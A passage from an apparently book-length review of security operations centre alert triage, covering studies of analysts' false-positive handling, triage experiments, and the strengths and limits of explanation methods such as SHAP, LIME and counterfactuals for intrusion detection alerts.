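Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 who worked in seven SOCs, mostly in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 2 disagreed. Opinion on missed attacks was much more divided: 5 agreed that their tools frequently miss them, 6 disagreed and 9 were neutral. (It is hard to know how anyone could answer that one confidently, since an analyst seldom hears about a miss.)

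In the interviews, analysts distinguished false alarms, which have no real security event behind them, from benign triggers, which are correct alerts that can be explained. Benign triggers made up about half of all alerts at the Illinois centre. The paper gives the example of a rule that detects a vulnerable version of Java. The alert is correct, but the company needs that version to run an old system, so the analyst closes the alert. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the perceived false positives to benign triggers. Failed attacks are a separate category because the activity was malicious.

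Academics tend to treat false positives as the main problem in intrusion detection, but an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff didn't consider them a significant issue. The difference may come from how analysts use the term. If they use it only for the detector's real errors, they might report few false positives while still spending most of the day closing alerts that need no action.

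A better detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would still flag an old version of Java, because that alert is correct. The alert is unimportant only because of what analysts know about their own network, and that knowledge goes out of date. An analyst who has closed the alert every morning for a year has learned that it means nothing on that machine, but the old Java would still make the machine attractive to an attacker.

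Other factors also encourage dismissal. Analysts in the interviews looked first at the tools they considered reliable, which puts alerts from less trusted tools at a disadvantage before anyone reads them. Alahmadi and colleagues also note that some SOCs judge staff by how many tickets they close. A quick dismissal raises that number immediately, and a wrong one usually has no consequences for the analyst. The interviewees also complained of alerts that lacked context or a stated reason.

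The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, so the sample was not random. Five of the seven SOCs sell monitoring to other organisations. The interviews are good evidence of how analysts talk about alerts, but they can't establish how often analysts miss an attack because they habitually dismiss alerts.

### Do false alarms make people miss attacks?

One theory is that analysts stop responding to alerts after enough false alarms. Roden (2019) tested this in a master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, using a simulated intrusion detection system called Cry Wolf.

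Roden divided 51 participants into two groups and asked them to classify alerts as malicious or benign. False alarms made up 50% of the alerts in one group and 96% in the other. To help them decide, participants had a playbook that listed typical travel times between places and a level of concern for each location. Roden expected the group with more false alarms to do worse and take longer.

People whose alerts were 50% false alarms finished 39% faster than the group with more false alarms, and their precision (here, the share of the alerts they called malicious that really were) was about 60% higher. But they caught only around 90% of the attacks, while the other group caught nearly all of them. The two groups were about equally good at recognising false alarms as harmless.

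The base rate could produce the difference in precision without any change in the participants' judgement. Suppose people in both groups correctly dismiss 80% of false alarms (an invented figure). In 100 alerts, the first group sees 50 attacks, catches 45 and wrongly escalates 10 false alarms, for a precision of 82%. The second group sees 4 attacks, catches all 4 and wrongly escalates about 19 false alarms, for a precision of 17%.

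The effect on missed attacks matters most here, and it goes against the theory. Roden suggests that many false alarms teach people what normal activity looks like, which makes abnormal activity stand out. That could be true, but only one in every 25 alerts in the 96% group was an attack, and at least one attack that everyone saw was designed to be obvious. With so few attacks, one easy case can strongly affect the results. An earlier experiment on malicious emails, which Roden reviews, found the opposite effect, with people least accurate when attacks were rarest.

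A single session also can't reproduce what presumably happened at Target. Participants in an experiment expect to find attacks, whereas an analyst may have closed the same generic alert every working day for months without finding one. Cry Wolf is a reason to doubt that a high proportion of false alarms is enough by itself to make people careless within an hour or so, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a year of false alarms.

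### What five analysts looked at, and what they skipped

Watching analysts investigate helps show how a dismissal happens. Kersten and colleagues, whose checklist appeared in the account of triage, watched the five interns at a commercial SOC.

Real attacks were too rare at the SOC for the researchers to wait for them, so they took recordings of network traffic from ten real malware attacks, changed the times and addresses to fit the SOC's customers, and replayed the traffic into its sensors. This produced 22 alerts that an analyst should escalate. The researchers mixed these with 178 alerts from the SOC's ordinary work that an analyst should dismiss, and split the 200 into ten sets of 20, with one attack in each. Each analyst worked through four sets, and two analysts investigated every set independently, which gave 400 investigations. The analysts thought aloud while the researchers recorded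 their voices and screens. Two researchers then noted from the transcripts each piece of information that an analyst had collected or remembered.

They sorted the information into the checklist's four kinds, listed here in the recommended order: relevance, related alerts, context and evidence of attack. Checking relevance meant, for instance, reading the rule behind the alert. Context included whether a connection had succeeded and how much data had left. Evidence of attack included how the suspected attack works and whether the outside address or file was known to be malicious.

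The analysts considered context in 97% of investigations, evidence of attack in 58%, relevance in 53% and related alerts in 48%. They took a median of eight actions to investigate each real attack, twice as many as for each harmless alert. But even for real attacks, they considered related alerts only half the time.

Remembering related alerts counted as considering them. Analysts drew on memory in this way in 22% of all investigations, with remarks such as "We have another SSH brute force, which happens quite often". (SSH is a way of logging in to a computer remotely, and brute force means guessing passwords.) An analyst searched the records to find out how often an alert had fired before in only one of 400 investigations. The analysts had three months' experience and already relied on their sense of what was common.

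Some of the skipping was reasonable. In 24 investigations, the analyst dismissed a harmless alert because the web server had returned a "404" code, meaning that the requested page didn't exist. If a suspicious site didn't have the file a computer requested, it hardly matters how malicious the site is. The risk comes when analysts look for a reason to stop investigating. One analyst began a routine scan alert by checking whether the connection had received a response, hoping it had failed so that the alert could be dismissed. That shortcut works well on scans, which made up more than half of the alerts, but badly on an attack whose first connection fails and whose second succeeds.

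The analysts had the same training and similar backgrounds, but they worked quite differently. Analysts 4 and 5 followed something close to the recommended order, and analyst 5 always began a real attack by reading the rule. Analysts 2 and 3 jumped between steps. In one investigation, analyst 3 opened a log, checked whether an address in it was malicious, realised it was the wrong log and went to find another, repeating this cycle eight times. Whether anyone looks at the alert history may therefore depend on which analyst is on shift.

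The Target alert's generic label gave the Minneapolis team little evidence of attack to start from. But a search for related alerts could have turned up the Symantec detection on the same server two days earlier, and FireEye's software had reportedly decoded the addresses where the stolen data would go. 3CX relied on an outside reputation check, which the interns also commonly used for evidence of attack.

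The experiment does not establish that skipping information led to wrong decisions, because Kersten and colleagues analysed what the analysts looked at, not how often they were right. The analysts were probably also more careful than usual, because they knew that researchers were watching and because 11% of their alerts came from successful attacks, far more than in ordinary work.

### A tool that suggests an order

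About a year later, the same researchers tried to help analysts with a tool built into the SOC's alert software. When an analyst pins an alert to the tool, it displays four tabs, one for each kind of information, in the recommended order. It fills in what it can collect automatically, and the analyst can click to run prepared searches, such as one for how often the alert has fired before. The analyst ticks off each completed item but doesn't have to follow the order or finish the list.

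Four new interns from the same programme used it on 18 of the original 200 alerts, ten from attacks and eight harmless. Two of them investigated each alert, making 36 investigations. The table shows the share of investigations in which analysts considered each kind of information, in this experiment and in the first.

| Information | Attacks, no tool | Attacks, with tool | Harmless, no tool | Harmless, with tool |
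|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Related alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| Context | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Evidence of attack | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

The gains are largest for relevance and related alerts, which the first group had skipped most often and which the tool lets analysts find with almost no effort. One analyst opened an alert's history and was surprised that it had fired 142 times. The researchers found no convincing change in the other two rows.

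The second group also needed fewer actions to investigate an attack, a median of 5.5 instead of 8. The tool saved no actions on harmless alerts, and sometimes it seems to have added work. One analyst found that a suspected data theft had involved no successful connection, which was enough to close the alert, but investigated the outside address anyway. After a few failed attempts, the analyst admitted to not really understanding the attack and dismissed the alert for the original reason. Kersten and colleagues suggest automating the handling of trivial alerts and keeping the tool for complicated or unfamiliar ones.

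One group had four analysts and the other had five, so a couple of unusually methodical people could account for much of the difference between the groups. The researchers also didn't assign analysts to the groups at random, since the two cohorts were a year apart. Giving analysts a tab for related alerts will get them to open it, but this experiment didn't measure whether they then make better decisions.

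The evidence on accuracy is the 167% rise in the odds of a correct classification from the group's earlier experiment, which had ten junior analysts. Odds are not probabilities. If p is the probability of being right, the odds are p / (1 − p), so an analyst who is right 80% of the time has odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. Raising the odds by 167% multiplies them by 2.67. What that does to the probability depends on where the analyst started:

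| Right before | Odds before | Odds after | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.67 | 73% |
| 80% | 4 | 10.7 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 | 24 | 96% |

An odds ratio of 2.67 means that an analyst who starts at 80% correct improves by 11 percentage points, which cuts errors by more than half. It doesn't mean that analysts became 2.67 times as likely to be right, which is impossible for anyone who already gets more than 37% of alerts right.

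The figure also covers all classifications. It doesn't separate attacks that analysts wrongly dismissed from harmless alerts they wrongly escalated, so it can't be used directly as an improvement in d.

### Right decisions, wrong reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) looked for earlier research on whether analysts who make the right call know why it was right. Among 257 documents, they found only one peer-reviewed study that came close to testing this on working analysts, and it had four participants.

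Researchers ran a study at a European security operations center (SOC) with 12 full-time analysts. They chose six cases from the SOC's own alarms, covering more than 30,000 logged events. In one, a scheduled vulnerability scan had set off 15 alerts in four hours. In another, developers' ordinary traffic had triggered the alerts. The others involved an unstable wireless connection, a routine Microsoft connectivity check that the detector had misclassified, an infected file that security software had already quarantined, and a blocked connection to an address that attackers use to control infected machines. For each case, the analysts decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote their reasons in their own words.

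Analysts made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. In at least 44% of cases, then, they made the right decision without giving the right reason.

The 83% score may slightly overstate the participants' ability, because four of the six cases seem to have had harmless causes, and someone who called everything a false alarm would have scored about 67%. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. Some participants complained of missing information, although the researchers had given them all the necessary tools. Similarly, the interns could have looked up an alert's history but didn't.

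The 39% may understate how well the analysts understood the alerts. The researchers counted imprecise explanations together with incorrect ones, and people often know more than they write in a text box. An experienced analyst might recognise a vulnerability scan on sight and write only "known false positive". The study covered 12 people and six cases at one SOC, so the exact percentage shouldn't be given much weight, and Moosmann and colleagues don't generalise from it.

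An analyst's reason for closing an alert affects how they handle the next one. An analyst who closes a scan alert because it came from the company's own scanner, running on schedule, will probably notice when a scan comes from somewhere else, while one who closes it because they think scan alerts are always harmless won't. Both decisions are scored as correct at the time, and a system such as AACT, which learns from analysts' decisions, records the same label for each.

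## What does an explanation of an alert tell the analyst?

Most explanation methods show why the model gave an alert its score, but the analyst wants to know what caused the activity, such as why a computer in the accounts office sent 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at two in the morning. These methods therefore can't show analysts the right reason for a decision, which might help if analysts often make the right decision for the wrong reason.

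Designers mostly choose among five kinds of explanation. For the upload, they might look like this:

| Kind | Question it addresses | Possible explanation of the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each input move the score? | Upload size +0.45, new destination +0.35 |
| Confidence | How likely is the verdict to be right? | Malicious, 85% |
| Similar past cases | Which earlier events looked like this one? | Three night-time uploads that analysts labelled as theft |
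| Counterfactual | What would have to differ for the verdict to change? | Benign if the computer had contacted this address before |
| Written rationale | What happened, in words? | "Large transfer to an unknown host, consistent with data theft" |

### Dividing a score between features

The attributions in the table are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payout is the change in the model's score.

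Suppose a simple detector uses only two features, whether an upload is large and whether its destination is new. To work out the score "without" a feature, SHAP averages the model's output over the values that feature might have taken. The detector's scores are:

| Features included | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Large upload only | 0.25 |
| New destination only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.85 |

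The credit each feature gets depends on the order in which the calculation adds them. If the upload comes first, it raises the score by 0.20 (from 0.05 to 0.25), and the destination then adds 0.60. If the destination comes first, it adds 0.10, and the upload then adds 0.70. SHAP averages over both orders:

- large upload: (0.20 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.45
- new destination: (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35

The two attributions sum to 0.80, which is exactly the rise from 0.05 to 0.85. For a model with M features, the attribution for feature i is

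φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and f(S) is the score with only those features included. With 20 features, the sum has 524,288 terms for each feature, so software usually estimates it or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes to depend on it more. These are sensible conditions for dividing up a score, but they concern only the model.

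Even as a description of the model, the attributions are incomplete, because they don't show how much of the score depends on the two features occurring together. A large upload alone raises the score by only 0.20, and a new destination alone by only 0.10. The other 0.50 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A second detector might also score 0.05 with neither feature and 0.85 with both, but 0.50 with only a large upload and 0.40 with only a new destination. Its attributions would also be 0.45 and 0.35. But if the analyst learns that the destination isn't new, the score should fall to 0.25 with the first detector and only to 0.50 with the second. The analyst can't tell from the attributions which detector is in use.

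The analyst most needs to know whether the upload was an approved backup, and the attributions can't settle that. Whether someone in IT moved the backup to a new provider last week or a thief is copying the company's files, the upload is large, the destination is new, the score is 0.85 and the attributions are 0.45 and 0.35. The detector has no feature for approved changes, so its output can't depend on whether anyone approved this one. Calculating the attributions more precisely wouldn't help. The analyst has to check the change records or ask IT.

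LIME, the other widely used attribution method, makes many altered copies of an alert, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the scores. Copies closer to the original count for more. The formula's weights show which features matter most for alerts like this one.

The simple detector has only four possible combinations of features, so the calculation is easy. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, the fit gives 0.53 to the upload and 0.43 to the destination. These add up to about 0.97, more than the actual rise of 0.80, and the formula gives the original alert a score of 0.79 instead of 0.85. A different weighting would give different numbers. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb, so its attributions may not add up to the score. One tool may therefore show an analyst 0.45 and another 0.53 for the same model and the same alert.

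### Confidence, past cases, counterfactuals and written rationales

A confidence of 85% doesn't explain the verdict, but if it is calibrated, it could help an analyst decide how closely to examine the alert. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that networks are often overconfident even though their outputs look like probabilities. Researchers usually measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group predictions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct, and average the gaps.

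*Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) reports average calibration errors of 0.68 and 1.98 percentage points for two deep-learning detectors. In the earlier calculation, an alert was worth reviewing if its chance of being an attack was above 0.0125%. Even the smaller error is more than 50 times that threshold. The error among low-scoring alerts may be much smaller than the average, but the average doesn't show whether it is.

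Good average calibration also doesn't help an analyst find the mistakes. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) tested models that detect anomalies in computer logs and found that their confidence in wrong verdicts frequently exceeded 0.9, even when the usual measures showed moderate calibration. This can happen even with perfect calibration, although the paper treats it as a calibration problem. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 verdicts, each with 99% confidence, and 100 are wrong. The detector is perfectly calibrated, but the analyst sees the same 99% on wrong verdicts as on correct ones. When attacks are rare, all 100 mistakes could be missed attacks.

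Some explanations give the analyst concrete examples of similar past cases. *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework* (Mane and Rao, 2021) applied several explanation methods to one neural network, using a standard set of labelled network records. For a record that the network classified as an attack, one of these methods, ProtoDash, retrieved five similar records from the training data and weighted them by similarity. The closest had a weight of 0.94 and the next only 0.04, so the explanation was effectively a single past case.

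Mane and Rao suggest that seeing similar past cases would help analysts decide more confidently, but their design shows only cases with the same label as the model's verdict. The network missed about 29% of the attacks in the test data. For each of those, an analyst would have seen only similar cases labelled harmless, with nothing to suggest a mistake. Showing the nearest cases with both labels would be fairer. Even then, the comparison would cover only the features that the sensors recorded, and a past label may be wrong, as were some of the labels that caused AACT's errors.

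A counterfactual shows the analyst a change that would have reversed the verdict. If the simple detector flags any score above 0.5, it would not have flagged the upload if the destination had been familiar (a score of 0.25) or the upload had been small (0.15). A real detector with dozens of features has many correct counterfactuals, so the software has to choose which to show, and it usually looks for the smallest change. In one of Mane and Rao's examples, raising three features from about zero to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.03 turned a "normal" verdict into "attack". Because the software had rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1, an analyst couldn't tell how many seconds a duration of 0.02 represented.

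Some counterfactuals are also impossible, such as a transfer with many packets and no bytes. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of intrusion detection for drones, limits counterfactuals to values within the range or categories already seen, and describes them as diagnostic evidence, not recommendations for action. That description seems right, because an analyst who knows that the upload would have passed with a familiar destination still doesn't know who owns the unfamiliar one.

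Written rationales are the easiest explanations to read, but they also make it easiest to add claims that the model's output doesn't support. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how an analyst might write up a SHAP explanation in which the connection's duration and bytes per second pushed the score towards "attack". The suggested report describes prolonged, high-volume transmission and "asymmetry in packet size" as an anomaly "consistent with exfiltrating behavior". But the feature it cites for the asymmetry counts packets and doesn't measure their size, and a long, fast transfer is just as consistent with a backup. The paper presents this wording as a factual basis for a forensic report, although the SHAP values don't identify theft. A language model that turns attributions into prose could add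 the same kind of unsupported claim.

### Four ways for an explanation to be good

People often praise an explanation as "good" or "accurate" without specifying which of these properties they mean:

- It is faithful to the model if it matches how the model actually produced its verdict.
- It is correct about the event if what it implies about the upload is true.
- It is understandable if the analyst who reads it comes away with the right meaning.
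- It is useful if it helps the analyst choose the next action.

An explanation can have any of these without the others. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns explicit rules from harmless traffic and uses those rules both to raise alerts and to explain them. Its explanations are faithful because the broken rule is the reason for the alert. For the upload, the rule might set a normal range for outgoing data at night. The upload falls outside that range whether a thief or a backup program sent it, so even a faithful explanation doesn't help the analyst determine which one did.

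A faithful explanation can also reveal that the model learned to rely on an irrelevant feature. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise traffic from computers infected with botnet malware. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign traffic, was 86.4%. SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on when a connection began. When they changed the start date of one harmless connection to four weeks earlier, the model went from rating it 65% likely to be malicious to rating it 94% likely to be benign. The date had helped only because the infections in the training data happened at particular times.

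Nadeem and colleagues removed the start time and another feature that reflected how the laboratory had collected the data, then retrained the model. Balanced accuracy fell to 74.4%. They considered this an improvement because the higher figure depended on patterns that wouldn't occur on a real network. SHAP helped the model's developers here because they could fix the model. But an analyst who saw "start time" near the top of an explanation might easily assume that the connection had happened at a suspicious hour.

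In another of their examples, the model classified a malicious connection as benign, and SHAP attributed this mostly to destination port 3389. Remote desktop software uses that port, and attackers often target it, so an analyst would expect it to make a connection more suspicious. But in the training data, the machines that used remote desktop were mostly harmless. The researchers had to look at the data as well as the SHAP values to find the cause of the mistake.

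A rationale can also be correct about the event without being faithful to the model. It might correctly describe the upload as a rescheduled backup when the model had responded to a port number. The analyst would close this alert correctly but learn nothing reliable about how the model will treat later alerts.

How well an analyst understands an explanation depends partly on what they already know. Nadeem and colleagues found that LIME gave very low weights to all features for almost all of their connections. They interpret this as low confidence in the prediction, given the alert's surroundings, and warn that an analyst who doesn't know the method could draw the wrong conclusion. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) includes a LIME explanation in which an alert counted as important partly because "SignatureIDSimilarity"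 was at most 0.01. To understand this explanation, an analyst would need to know how the software calculates that similarity.

The explanation "large upload, new destination" is faithful, true and easy to understand, but not very useful, because it mostly repeats the alert. The name of the program that sent the files would probably help more, even if the model never used that information, because the analyst could check whether the program was the company's backup software.

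### Testing an explanation by deleting features

Of the four properties, faithfulness is the easiest to test without involving people. In a deletion test, researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score for its original verdict falls. If those features drove the score, it should fall sharply.

For the upload, SHAP ranks size above destination. This ranking passes the test because deleting the size lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.15, while deleting the destination lowers it only to 0.25. The result would be the same if the upload were an approved backup, because the test uses only the model's outputs and no information about what happened. The test also doesn't involve an analyst, so it can't show whether anyone would understand the explanation or do anything differently after reading it.

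Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) used deletion tests to compare six explanation methods in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They deleted features in order of importance and calculated the area under the curve of the model's falling score, so a smaller area is better. They call this measure "descriptive accuracy", a slightly unfortunate name, since an explanation can do well on it while the model is wrong. The four systems they tested detect Android malware, malicious PDF files and flaws in source code, not attacks in network traffic.

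The differences were large. On one Android detector, integrated gradients scored best at 0.446, compared with 0.580 for LIME and 0.891 for SHAP (lower is better). Integrated gradients uses the network's internal calculations, adding up how sensitive the output is to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME did about as well as integrated gradients on the source-code system (0.571 against 0.574), so its weaker result on Android apps doesn't carry over to every task. The SHAP results come from a version that estimates Shapley values by sampling, so they may not hold for exact Shapley values.

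Deleting a feature is harder than it sounds. For two of the systems, Warnecke and colleagues replaced deleted features with zero. On network traffic, that could create a 20-minute transfer of no data, and the model's response to such an impossible event might reveal little about how it handles real ones. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the top features with values drawn from the training data instead. With p(x) for the original probability of the predicted class, their measure for the top k features is

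Δₖ = p(x) − average of p(x with the top k features replaced).

They averaged this over k from 1 to 5. Every replacement value came from real data, but it might still be inconsistent with the unchanged features.

Which explanation method ranks as most faithful can depend on the test. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports three tests of faithfulness, one of which deletes important features. On network intrusions, the paper's own system, XSEC, came first in the other two. Occlusion, which finds important features by blanking out parts of the input, came first in the deletion test. This isn't very surprising, since occlusion is itself based on deletion. A buyer who is told that an explanation is "faithful" should ask which test it passed.

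### When explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often highlight different features of the same alert. Nadeem and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on a false alarm from their botnet detector. SHAP gave the largest attribution to the connection's state, while LIME gave it a weight of only 0.01 and ranked the source port first. Across 140 connections, the two methods disagreed on the top three features 25.5% of the time.

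*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports much better agreement between LIME and SHAP, with the same top three features in 91.4% of 500 cases from a cloud security system. Most of the disagreements involved two features with nearly equal SHAP values, which would hardly matter to an analyst. However, the paper describes the SHAP tool as incompatible with the detector that made these 500 decisions, so it is unclear what LIME was compared with.

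Agreement was worse in the tests by Warnecke and colleagues. On the system that looked for flaws in source code, each of the six methods ranked a different set of features in its top ten. In one example, integrated gradients marked an instruction as important to the detection, while LIME marked the same instruction as evidence against it. Some methods also vary between runs on the same input. LEMNA, which was designed for security, relies on random changes to the input, and two runs on one PDF file gave noticeably different rankings. SHAP produced only zeros for one harmless Android app.

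Correlated features cause a subtler disagreement. For example, uploads with more bytes also tend to contain more packets. Suppose a model uses only the byte count, which raises its score from 0.05 to 0.85, and that the byte count can be worked out from the packet count. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using what can be inferred from the known features about the others, so bytes and packets get 0.40 each, even though the model ignores packets. Many implementations simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which gives bytes the full 0.80 and packets zero.

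Both answers are defensible, because the even split reflects the information in the data and the other reflects what the model uses. But under the independence assumption, the software also scores combinations that never occur, such as 40 gigabytes in ten packets. With the even split, an analyst who sees "packet count +0.40" could waste time looking for something odd about the packets when the model never used packet count.

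SHAP and LIME measure slightly different things, so they can disagree without either being faulty. If both rank upload size as the most important feature, the analyst can be more confident that size drove the score, but not much more confident that the upload is malicious, since it may still be a backup.

### The semantic gap

An anomaly detector finds that an event differs from normal traffic, but the people running the network need to know what the event means. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson called this problem the semantic gap in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on why machine learning had seen so little use in working intrusion detection systems. What an event means depends partly on local rules. Sending company files to a private storage account might be forbidden at a bank and routine at a small design firm, though the traffic looks the same.

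A feature attribution doesn't close this gap, because it breaks one statistical result into smaller statistical results. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that SHAP and LIME describe associations within a model and don't by themselves establish that a feature caused anything or that its apparent meaning is correct. *xNIDS*, by Wei, Li and colleagues, also blames a semantic gap for the difficulty of acting on what deep-learning detectors find. It adds that mistakes are so serious that network operators are unwilling to respond based on a detection alone.

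In July, Kumar and Thing (2026) presented EXP-SEC, a more recent attempt to narrow the gap, in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Its forensic module isolates the packets or the connection that probably caused the alert. An explanation module then attributes the verdict to features and groups of features. The groups can overlap and differ in importance. A mapping module translates the result into terms that security analysts use.

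For the upload, the forensic module might pick out one connection from everything the accounts computer did that night. The explanation module might put bytes, packets and duration in a group for the volume of data, and count duration again in a group for timing. This would help with the correlated features, because the analyst would no longer have to interpret separate numbers for bytes and packets. The mapping module might then produce "unusually large outbound transfer to a new external host". (These details are an illustration, not an example from the paper.)

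An explanation that translates features into security terms and identifies the connection involved would be more useful than a list of feature names, because it would save the analyst a search and give them something to check. But a designer has to decide that a certain group of features means "data theft" and not "large transfer", and if that decision is wrong, the explanation will be wrong too, however fluent it sounds. The explanation also can't include facts that the traffic doesn't contain, such as whether anyone approved a backup.

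Kumar and Thing found that EXP-SEC did better than xNIDS on measures that account for groups and overlaps, as expected of a method built around them, and about as well on conventional measures, including descriptive accuracy and stability. They also demonstrated the format of EXP-SEC's explanations on one detector. The abstract reports no test with analysts, so it offers no evidence that analysts understand these explanations better or make better decisions with them.

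Such tests have long been unusual in this field. In a 2022 survey, Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and chose 75 for close study. Of the 75, 58% aimed to support the people who use a model, but only 14% of the work they reviewed included a user study, and the median study had 8 participants. Researchers have published a lot since then, but this shortage of user studies helps explain why they have measured faithfulness far more often than usefulness.

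### Attackers supply some of the evidence

In intrusion detection, unlike in most uses of machine learning, someone may be trying to make the explanation misleading. The detector and the explanation method both use records of network activity, and some of those records come from the intruder's own activity. An intruder has at least some choice over how much data to send, where and when.

Nadeem and colleagues review research, much of it on images, in which small changes to an input altered the explanation without altering the verdict, or the reverse. An intruder has less freedom to change network traffic, because they still have to get the files out. But an explanation that passed every deletion test on ordinary data can still mislead an analyst about an attack. Showing the analyst similar past cases has the same weakness, because an attack that resembles a backup will tend to bring up old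 backups. The analyst therefore needs at least one piece of evidence that the intruder probably could not have written, such as the IT department's record of approving the new backup.

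## Do working analysts want explanations, and do they use them?

In interviews, most security staff say explanations would help them. But when researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, recorded how a team of analysts worked, the analysts seldom opened the explanations they had. One reason for the difference is that analysts who ask for an explanation often want to understand the attack, but the software explains the model.

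Much of the evidence on what practitioners want comes from four studies. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, 2023) interviewed people in a range of security jobs. Eriksson and Grov (*Towards XAI in the SOC*, 2022) showed SHAP and LIME explanations to staff at one SOC. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (*Too Much to Trust?*, 2025) combined a survey with interviews. The fourth is the US Navy study by Oesch and colleagues.

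| Study | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Mink and colleagues | 18 practitioners, only 2 of them with the job title of security analyst | Discuss their tools and four sample explanations for about an hour |
| Eriksson and Grov | 10 people in direct or supporting roles at one SOC | Compare an alert from a rule with one from a learned model |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 248 survey respondents and 24 interviewees | Describe their work and judge mock dashboards and sample explanations |
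| Oesch and colleagues | 6 US Navy analysts | Look for simulated attacks, with 75 minutes on each tool |

### False alarms or opacity?

The practitioners in the study by Mink and colleagues complained more about false alarms than about being unable to see how machine learning reaches its verdicts. Researchers who develop explanation methods often assume that this opacity is why SOCs avoid machine learning. One manager said that customers frustrated by false alarms will immediately throw a tool out. Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, since every tool misses some and another tool may catch them.

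Ten of the 18 participants named effectiveness as a factor in choosing a tool, and ten named usability, which includes how easily people can understand the output. The paper's counts therefore don't settle whether false alarms or hard-to-understand output is the bigger problem. The case for putting false alarms first is that participants described them as a reason to stop using a tool altogether.

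This priority makes sense given how rare attacks are. In the earlier example, a good detector raised 1,099 alarms, of which 99 were real. If each alarm came with an explanation that took 30 seconds to read, an analyst would need about nine hours to read them all. Cutting the false alarms tenfold would reduce that to less than two hours, and would also leave 900 fewer false alarms to investigate.

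Participants usually found rules easier to interpret than learned models, but a complex rule can be hard to follow, especially for someone who didn't write it. One manager described colleagues looking for whoever wrote a signature to ask what it meant. Another participant checked rules and learned models in much the same way, by running them on old data and looking for false alarms.

More recent interviews suggest that missed attacks now worry people more. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about language models. As participants delegated more work to these models, they became less concerned about false alarms and more concerned about attacks missed through overreliance. The two studies covered different people and different tools, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind, but the difference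 is understandable. One manager in the earlier study didn't know anyone who would react to an alert without investigating it first, and false alarms waste time when people investigate every alert. If software does the investigating instead, there may be nobody to notice its mistakes.

### Checking the model and understanding the attack

Mink and colleagues asked 18 participants about four kinds of explanation: influential features, the model's confidence, similar examples, and the history of the file or address in question. Each appealed to 14 to 16 of them. But most participants were imagining how they would use these explanations. Only three had worked with highlighted features and seven with confidence scores.

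Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the security event. The explanations served the first purpose better. Several participants would use highlighted features to compare the model's reasoning with their own. Nobody mentioned confidence as a way to understand an event, which is reasonable, since a percentage doesn't show what an attacker did.

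To understand an event or choose a response, participants wanted to know who was attacking and why, how colleagues had handled similar cases, and which addresses or ports to block. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's "check engine" light, which comes on without showing what is wrong.

They disagreed about whether software should recommend actions. The manager who asked for addresses to block also warned that specific advice is riskier than a general explanation, because acting on bad advice can make things worse. Another manager's SOC already had playbooks (approved steps for each type of event), and the software's advice might repeat or contradict them.

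They also disagreed about confidence scores. One manager suggested investigating anything below 70% certainty by hand, while a researcher said that a figure like 72% makes security people nervous. That worry seems justified if the manager's rule also applies to benign verdicts. If a well-calibrated model calls an alert benign with 71% confidence, there is still a 29% chance that it is an attack, and under the rule nobody would investigate it. In the earlier calculation, a $10 review was worthwhile even when the chance of an attack was only 0.0125%.

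A few participants thought explanations could do harm. One security engineer worried that a wrong explanation might persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Interviews can't measure how often this happens.

### SHAP and LIME beside a port scan

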